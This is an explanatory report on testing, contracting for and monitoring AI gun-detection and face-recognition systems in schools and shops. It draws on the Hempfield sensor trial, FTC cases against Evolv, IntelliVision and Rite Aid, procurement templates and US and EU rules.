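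Hempfield's school board approved the agreement on December 8, 2025, at a fee of $60,000 a year for the first three years. Later that month, the school had sensors at five doorways. By November 2026 it had switched them off. TechSpot reports that they had raised many false alarms over binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school never launched the system full-time, and the district will get its money back.

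Smith blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency" and said Hempfield was a testing site, not an operational deployment. That is consistent with the original plan, under which districts would commit only if the system met its targets. Smith added that CurvePoint had no date for any operational deployment.

The trial saved the district up to $180,000 in fees over the first three years. It may also have prevented the school from relying on the sensor as its main protection. The school has kept its OpenGate walk-through detectors instead.

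The target was probably too generous. Even the 4% false positive rate from CurvePoint's laboratory tests would mean about 40 false alarms a day at a school with 1,000 students. A pass mark of, say, two false alarms a day would have protected the school better.

#### What the trial left out

During Hempfield's trial, CurvePoint's system kept collecting data on students to improve the model. Chartiers Valley's superintendent told Reese that it was "neat" to watch the model get "crisper and more accurate". This is a sensible way to develop a product but a poor way to evaluate it, because a model that learns from the same students every morning may come to recognise their particular binders and bottles, and then do worse at the next school.

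TechSpot's account gives no count of the false alarms and mentions no test with hidden replica guns, so the sensor's miss rate at Hempfield is unknown. The false alarms were reason enough for the school to reject the product, but it would have needed to know the miss rate before accepting it.

In February 2026, about two months after Hempfield installed its sensors, the school board in Montoursville, Pennsylvania, approved a contract for sensors at four doors of its high school, according to a CurvePoint press release (2026). If Hempfield had published its false alarms every month, the Montoursville board could have looked at two months of real results before it voted.

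A trial can also support a purchase. In October 2023, Hempfield's high school searched students at the door after three of them were caught passing handguns, and the district arranged to try out OpenGate weapons detectors the following February (Maruca, *Hempfield Area moves forward with weapons detector trial at high school*). In July 2024, it bought six of them for a little under $111,300 (Maruca, 2024, *Hempfield Area to spend $111K for 6 weapons detectors*). WPXI reports that the district is now adding detectors at its elementary schools, paid for by a federal safety grant.

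### What a small buyer can afford

A small district might say that it has neither the money nor the staff for any of this. Here is a rough budget for the example trial, with invented prices:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 40 volunteers for 4 hours each, at $20 an hour | $3,200 |
| Police cover, 32 hours at $75 | $2,400 |
| Planning, reviewing alerts and scoring, 100 hours at $50 | $5,000 |
| Two people trying to defeat the software, 32 hours in all at $50 | $1,600 |
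| Replicas and signs | $400 |
| **Total** | **$12,600** |

A large district can easily justify the cost of the trial. Maryland's inspector general found that Baltimore County had allocated $560,000 a year for its Omnilert system, according to Matthews, so the trial would cost about 2% of one year's spending. That allocation is about $3,400 for each of the county's 165 schools. But a single-school district paying the same price per school would spend more on the trial than on three years of the software. The objection is therefore a good one against a full trial in every small district.

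#### Sharing the walks

Small districts can share the testing. CurvePoint planned to run its pilot in 15 districts. If 15 districts each tested a product with 20 walks and had no misses, each could show only that the miss rate was below 13.9%. Together they would have 300 walks without a miss, enough to show an average miss rate below 1%.

This works only if all the districts test the same version at the same threshold, using the same procedure. The combined miss rate can also hide poor results at one school. If the software missed half the guns at one school and none at the other 14, the combined miss rate would be 3.3%. Each district should therefore look at its own results as well as the combined ones.

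Districts could also supply independent testers for each other. Staff from a neighbouring district have no reason to defend the purchase, and they know what conditions in a school are like day to day, including in wet weather. A local university or police academy could supply testers too.

#### Using somebody else's test

An outside laboratory can test a product once for many buyers. In September 2026, for example, Garrett Metal Detectors (2026) announced that its Paragon walk-through detector had completed the testing process of Britain's National Protective Security Authority. That is more useful than a vendor's own demonstration, but a buyer can't infer a detection rate from "completed" and would still have to ask what the detector missed, how often it raised false alarms and which setting the testers used.

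Who pays for the test also matters. Evolv paid NCS4 for its test and helped choose the criteria. A group of districts or a state government could pay instead and insist that the results be published. In 2025 a Tennessee legislator proposed grants for districts to pilot weapons detection systems, according to Education Week (2026). A state that funds pilots could require every district to use the same procedure and publish its results, so that the separate purchases formed one large trial.

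If a good outside test already exists, the district can skip most of the walks and concentrate on each school's cameras, lighting and staff, which no laboratory can test. The coverage check takes a day, and shadow mode requires little beyond the time of the person who checks the alerts. One Saturday is probably long enough for 29 walks with replicas, which would show a miss rate below 10% if the software detected every gun.

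Even an informal warning from another buyer can help. Before Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina had resolved the problems with its Evolv scanners, officials from another district warned that they had got a Glock handgun through theirs undetected. Education Week (2023) reports that the public learned of this only because Vice News obtained 2,000 internal emails. The other district had in effect run a seeded trial with a single gun, and had apparently shared the result privately.

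## Contract terms, advertising law and checks after purchase

A buyer can usually run a realistic trial only if the vendor agrees to one, and the contract may forbid publishing the results. The best time to ask for a trial and the right to publish its results is before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale. A buyer who waits may have to rely on advertising law, which has helped some schools leave their contracts but can't tell a buyer how often a product fails at a particular site.

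### What vendors disclose when buyers only ask

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that the city of San José founded in 2023, publishes free templates for buying AI. It had over 850 member agencies by August 2025, according to one of its presentations (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The FactSheet template contains 23 questions for vendors on topics such as training data and performance.

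Vendors' answers often lack detail. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed FactSheets for *Disclosure or Marketing?* and found that 21 gave no performance results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a performance measure but gave no number. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and no vendor reported a test on a public dataset. The FactSheets covered many kinds of AI, so they don't show how camera vendors behave, but a school that sends out the form should expect some missing answers.

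Vendors have reasons to write little in a FactSheet. The answers are voluntary and often public, and the vendors worried about legal risk and competitors. Many treated the form as marketing. The coalition mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete and leaves each agency to judge whether the answers are accurate.

One vendor, when asked about poor operating conditions, wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". A school given such a vague answer could describe its car park at dusk and ask for the miss rate there. If the vendor has no figure, the contract should provide for a test.

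### Five terms to ask for

Few public contracts seem to contain much about testing. The Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Only about 200 of them (5.3%) concerned transparency, including audits and reporting, which is fewer than one per contract on average.

The GovAI Coalition also offers a legal addendum that agencies can attach to a contract. The addendum's headings include performance, notice, monitoring and auditing, according to the coalition's slides. A buyer of a vision product can start with it and add more specific terms.

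#### The right to test and publish

The contract should let the buyer test the product with its own targets, during the trial and throughout the contract, and publish the results. It should also allow outside testers, since a small district may need a neighbour's help. The vendor can have, say, 14 days to correct factual errors, but should not be able to block publication. Without these limits, a vendor may use the review to try to rewrite the findings, as Evolv tried to do with the NCS4 report.

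Two FTC settlements contain wording that a buyer could use in a contract. The *Decision and Order* for the pharmacy chain Rite Aid requires tests under conditions that "materially replicate" those of actual use. That phrase would make it harder for a vendor to substitute an easy laboratory test. The *Decision and Order* for the face recognition company IntelliVision requires test records to include the dates, the method, the number of people and images, and any changes made to the images. The company must also keep information that "calls into question or contradicts the results".

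#### Access to raw scores and logs

For every alert, the buyer needs the time, camera, score, threshold, software version and each reviewer's decision. According to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid's alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

Scores below the alert threshold can also help show whether a camera is working. Suppose software on 400 cameras raises 60 alerts a day. If the alerts are evenly spread, each camera raises one about every seven days, and a working camera has a 35% chance of raising none in a given week. A week without alerts is therefore weak evidence that a camera is broken. But if each camera normally produces 20 below-threshold scores a day, a day without any almost certainly means that something is wrong.

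#### Notice of updates

An update can change the miss rate, so the vendor should announce each one in advance and say what has changed. The buyer can then test the new version on video saved from its trial before accepting it. Urgent security fixes may need an exception. A vendor that runs one version for all customers may be unable to keep one school on the old version, but it could give the school early access to the new one.

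California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* lets a court tell a contractor to stop supplying generative AI that the contractor had not reported. A school could ask for the same right over a new detection model.

#### Payment tied to measured results

Suppose a district pays $60,000 a year and withholds $20,000 of it if the software misses more than six guns in 120 test walks. Software that truly misses 5% of guns, the rate the district wanted, would still fail the test by chance about 39% of the time. A sensible vendor would raise its price to cover that risk.

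A smaller deduction for each miss works better. At $1,000 per miss, up to $20,000, these are the average deductions:

| True miss rate | Average misses in 120 walks | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.6 | $3,600 |
| 5% | 6 | $6,000 |
| 10% | 12 | $12,000 |

The district should also deduct perhaps $5 for each false alarm that reaches its staff. Six a day for 180 days would come to $5,400. If only misses cost the vendor money, the vendor could lower the threshold and leave the school to deal with the extra alarms.

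#### Exit and refund

A buyer needs the right to end the contract if the product fails a test or the vendor changes the software without notice. Hempfield had that right and is getting its money back. The sums at stake can be much larger. According to NBC Chicago, a school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent over $2.5 million on Evolv scanners for five high schools. The district's data showed that the scanners detected five knives and repeatedly gave false alarms on items such as laptops.

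The contract should specify who pays to remove the equipment and how much of the unused fee the vendor returns. The buyer should also look for disclaimers that could undermine other terms, such as a promised miss rate. Rite Aid's first vendor, for example, stated in its contract that it made "no representations or warranties" about the accuracy of its face recognition.

### Vendors' reasons for restricting tests

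Some vendors, like Evolv, argue that published results help attackers. The buyer could keep successful methods of evasion private and give the vendor 90 days to fix any serious weakness before publishing the miss rate. Without a fixed deadline, the vendor might delay publication indefinitely by leaving the weakness unfixed.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for a vendor to refuse a test, because testers can walk past a camera and record what happens without seeing the vendor's code. Raw scores are more sensitive, because a competitor with enough of them could train an imitation. The buyer can agree to use the scores only for evaluation and to publish only totals.

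A vendor may also reasonably fear that an inexperienced buyer will run a bad test and damage its reputation. The vendor could read the test plan in advance, send an observer and publish a reply beside the results, but it shouldn't learn the order of the walks. Putting the software version and date on the report helps readers see when the result is out of date.

Vendors are sometimes more open when they trust the buyer. An agency employee told Kuehnert and colleagues that one vendor had answered as well as it could because it knew the questions weren't a "gotcha". A private conversation before the trial may therefore reveal weaknesses that the vendor would not put on a public form. The buyer still needs the right to test, since the vendor may not know how its product performs at the buyer's site.

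### What the FTC required of three companies

The FTC can act against companies that make misleading claims or treat consumers unfairly. Its cases against Evolv and IntelliVision concerned the vendors' advertising. It also brought a case against Rite Aid, a buyer of AI vision technology. All three companies settled without admitting the allegations.

| Company | Claim or conduct | Evidence the FTC found missing | Main remedy |
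|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% | Adequate support for the claims | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel |
| IntelliVision | Its face recognition had "zero gender or racial bias" and a photo or video could not fool it | Any test supporting the bias claim, and sufficient tests of resistance to fakes | Claims require competent, documented testing |
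| Rite Aid | It used face recognition to find suspected shoplifters, and staff acted on false matches | Accuracy tests before or during use | A five-year ban on face recognition in its shops |

#### Evolv

The court order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a judge signed on December 5, 2024, still allows Evolv to advertise its accuracy if it has competent and reliable evidence for each claim. That evidence must come from objective work by qualified people using methods that their profession accepts. The order sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require tests in schools, so a school could learn little from a compliant claim about how well the product would work at its own entrance.

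The order gave schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 60 days to cancel. Schools that cancelled would owe only fees already due, but they would get no refund. The order excluded any school that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or deployed additional ones more than 45 days after the first.

A school could have piloted the scanner for a month, and so lost the right to cancel, without learning anything about its miss rate. The FTC presumably thought that schools with a long pilot had seen the product for themselves.

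FTC commissioners disagreed about even this limited exit. Melissa Holyoak objected that it "rewrites existing contracts". Andrew Ferguson thought it qualified as an injunction because it required Evolv to send notices and stop collecting certain fees. Schools would be unwise to count on a regulator to get them out of a contract.

#### IntelliVision

IntelliVision claimed to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. But according to the FTC's *Complaint*, its algorithms were outside the top 100 in NIST's tests in December 2023 when ranked by how often they failed to match two pictures of the same person. Any customer could have checked this on NIST's website.

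The company also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures. Variants can help a model work across different angles and lighting, but they don't add new people to the training data. A buyer should ask how many different people or guns the training images show, as well as how many images there are.

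The order became final in January 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports. It includes no fine.

In April 2025 the FTC brought a comparable case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that the software had scored only 53% in independent tests on general text. The company had developed the model for academic writing, so distribution shift probably caused the gap.

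#### Rite Aid

The FTC's case against Rite Aid shows that a buyer can face legal action for failing to test. According to the complaint, the chain piloted the system in a few shops but never measured how many matches were false. It then expanded the system, and later switched to a second vendor without asking for test results.

Some of the errors were easy to spot. In five days, one picture on the watchlist produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 shops across the country. The system also raised more than 2,000 alerts so soon before or after an alert for the same picture at another shop that nobody could plausibly have travelled between the two. Any chain can search its logs for such alerts without knowing who the people were. This gives a minimum count of errors, because false matches can also occur in plausible places.

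Staff were supposed to record the outcome of every alert, but they left about two-thirds unrecorded between December 2019 and July 2020. Suppose a shop has 9,000 alerts, records outcomes for 3,000 and marks 1,500 of those as false. The true share of false alerts could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, depending on the other 6,000. Carefully checking a random sample of 200 alerts would give the share to within about seven percentage points.

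After one false match, Rite Aid staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid said it had used facial recognition in a "small group of stores" and had stopped using it more than three years before the settlement, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023). The FTC put the number of stores in the hundreds.

Besides the ban, Rite Aid had to delete the pictures it had collected and any models developed from them. If it uses another biometric surveillance system, it must test the system before use and at least once a year. The tests must measure the error rate, look for differences between groups and check results against outside evidence, such as identity documents. These duties bind only Rite Aid, but they would make a good checklist for any shop with a watchlist.

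### Rules on testing before use

US federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, under Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The term roughly means AI that plays a main part in decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Testing has to reflect the results an agency expects in the real world, and agencies must keep monitoring the AI after deployment. If the vendor won't share its model, the agency must test in another way, for example by submitting its own images. Agencies had a year to comply. They can grant waivers, and small pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

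A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases and applies to new solicitations from October 2025. It directs agencies to seek contract terms that let them monitor performance and learn of new AI features before the vendor adds them. Neither memorandum binds states, school districts or private companies.

The European Union's AI Act applies more widely, covering vendors and both public and private users. It classes many uses of face recognition as high-risk. Vendors of high-risk systems must test them before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, make them suitably accurate and robust, and state their accuracy in the instructions. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

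The Act also allows vendors to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, normally for up to six months and with participants' consent, but it doesn't entitle buyers to a trial at their own sites. Software that only detects guns isn't named on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a European school buying it may have no more protection than an American one.

The Act originally applied most of these duties from August 2, 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. A buyer should check which date is in force before relying on these duties.

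An American school district therefore usually has to create its own testing requirement. The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics shows one way to do so. Agencies complete the assessment during procurement and use it to decide what to require in the contract.

### Why a passed trial expires

Suppose the example district fixes its car park lights, and the gun detection software passes a new trial in May. By December, students are arriving in the dark in heavy coats, the vendor has updated the model twice, and a contractor has knocked a camera slightly out of position while painting. The May result came from an earlier version of the model, tested under different conditions.

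The district needn't repeat the whole trial after every change:

| Change | Reasonable check |
|---|---|
| New software version or threshold | Run it on the saved trial video, then do a few live walks |
| New, moved or reset camera | Repeat the coverage check and walks at that camera |
| New season | Test at the darkest busy hour and in typical clothing |
| New safety staff or phone system | Repeat the alert and cancellation exercise |
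| Rumours that students have found a trick | Have testers try it while the school is closed |

The saved video can't reveal a dirty lens, because it was recorded before the lens got dirty, so live walks are still necessary even if the software hasn't changed.

#### Small checks every month

The district could do ten walks with replica guns each month, on a day when the school is closed and with the same precautions as in the trial. It might investigate whenever the system misses three or more. If the walks are independent, these are the chances that the rule is triggered:

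| True miss rate | In one month | At least once in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 15% | 18% | 45% |
| 30% | 62% | 94% |
| 50% | 95% | Over 99% |

The checks would quickly reveal a severe failure but could easily miss a rise from 5% to 15%. Combining nine months of checks would give 90 walks and make such a rise easier to detect. Even if nothing had changed, the district would have about a 10% chance of at least one unnecessary investigation in that time, which seems acceptable.

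The walks should cover different cameras each month, on dates and at times the vendor's analysts can't predict.

#### Watching for drift between checks

Drift is a gradual change in the images or in the product's performance. Between seeded checks, the district can track the number of alerts per camera, the range of scores and picture brightness. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to check the camera, but it doesn't show whether the software has become better or worse. Fewer alerts could mean that an update has reduced false alarms or that the camera now points at a wall.

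Drift can also leave the number of alerts unchanged. If students start carrying bags that hide guns better, the software may miss more guns while raising the same number of false alarms. Only a seeded check is likely to reveal this before someone brings in a real gun.

#### When to suspend a product

The buyer should decide in advance what would make it suspend the product, because staff may be reluctant to switch off something expensive. Triggers could include a failed follow-up test, an unannounced update or a police response to an alert that reviewers had already cancelled.

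For face recognition, removing one picture may be enough. The order against Rite Aid requires the company to review any watchlist at least monthly and remove pictures linked to two or more wrong results. But a picture that produced 900 alerts in five days could produce about 5,400 in a month. Software that automatically blocks a picture after its second confirmed error would prevent most of these alerts.

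Suspending gun detection is harder, because software that misses 30% of visible guns still finds the rest. If the software misses too many guns, the school can leave it running but stop relying on it, for example by putting a guard back at the door. If false alarms lead to dangerous responses, the school can return to the trial's arrangement, in which only one trained person receives the alerts.
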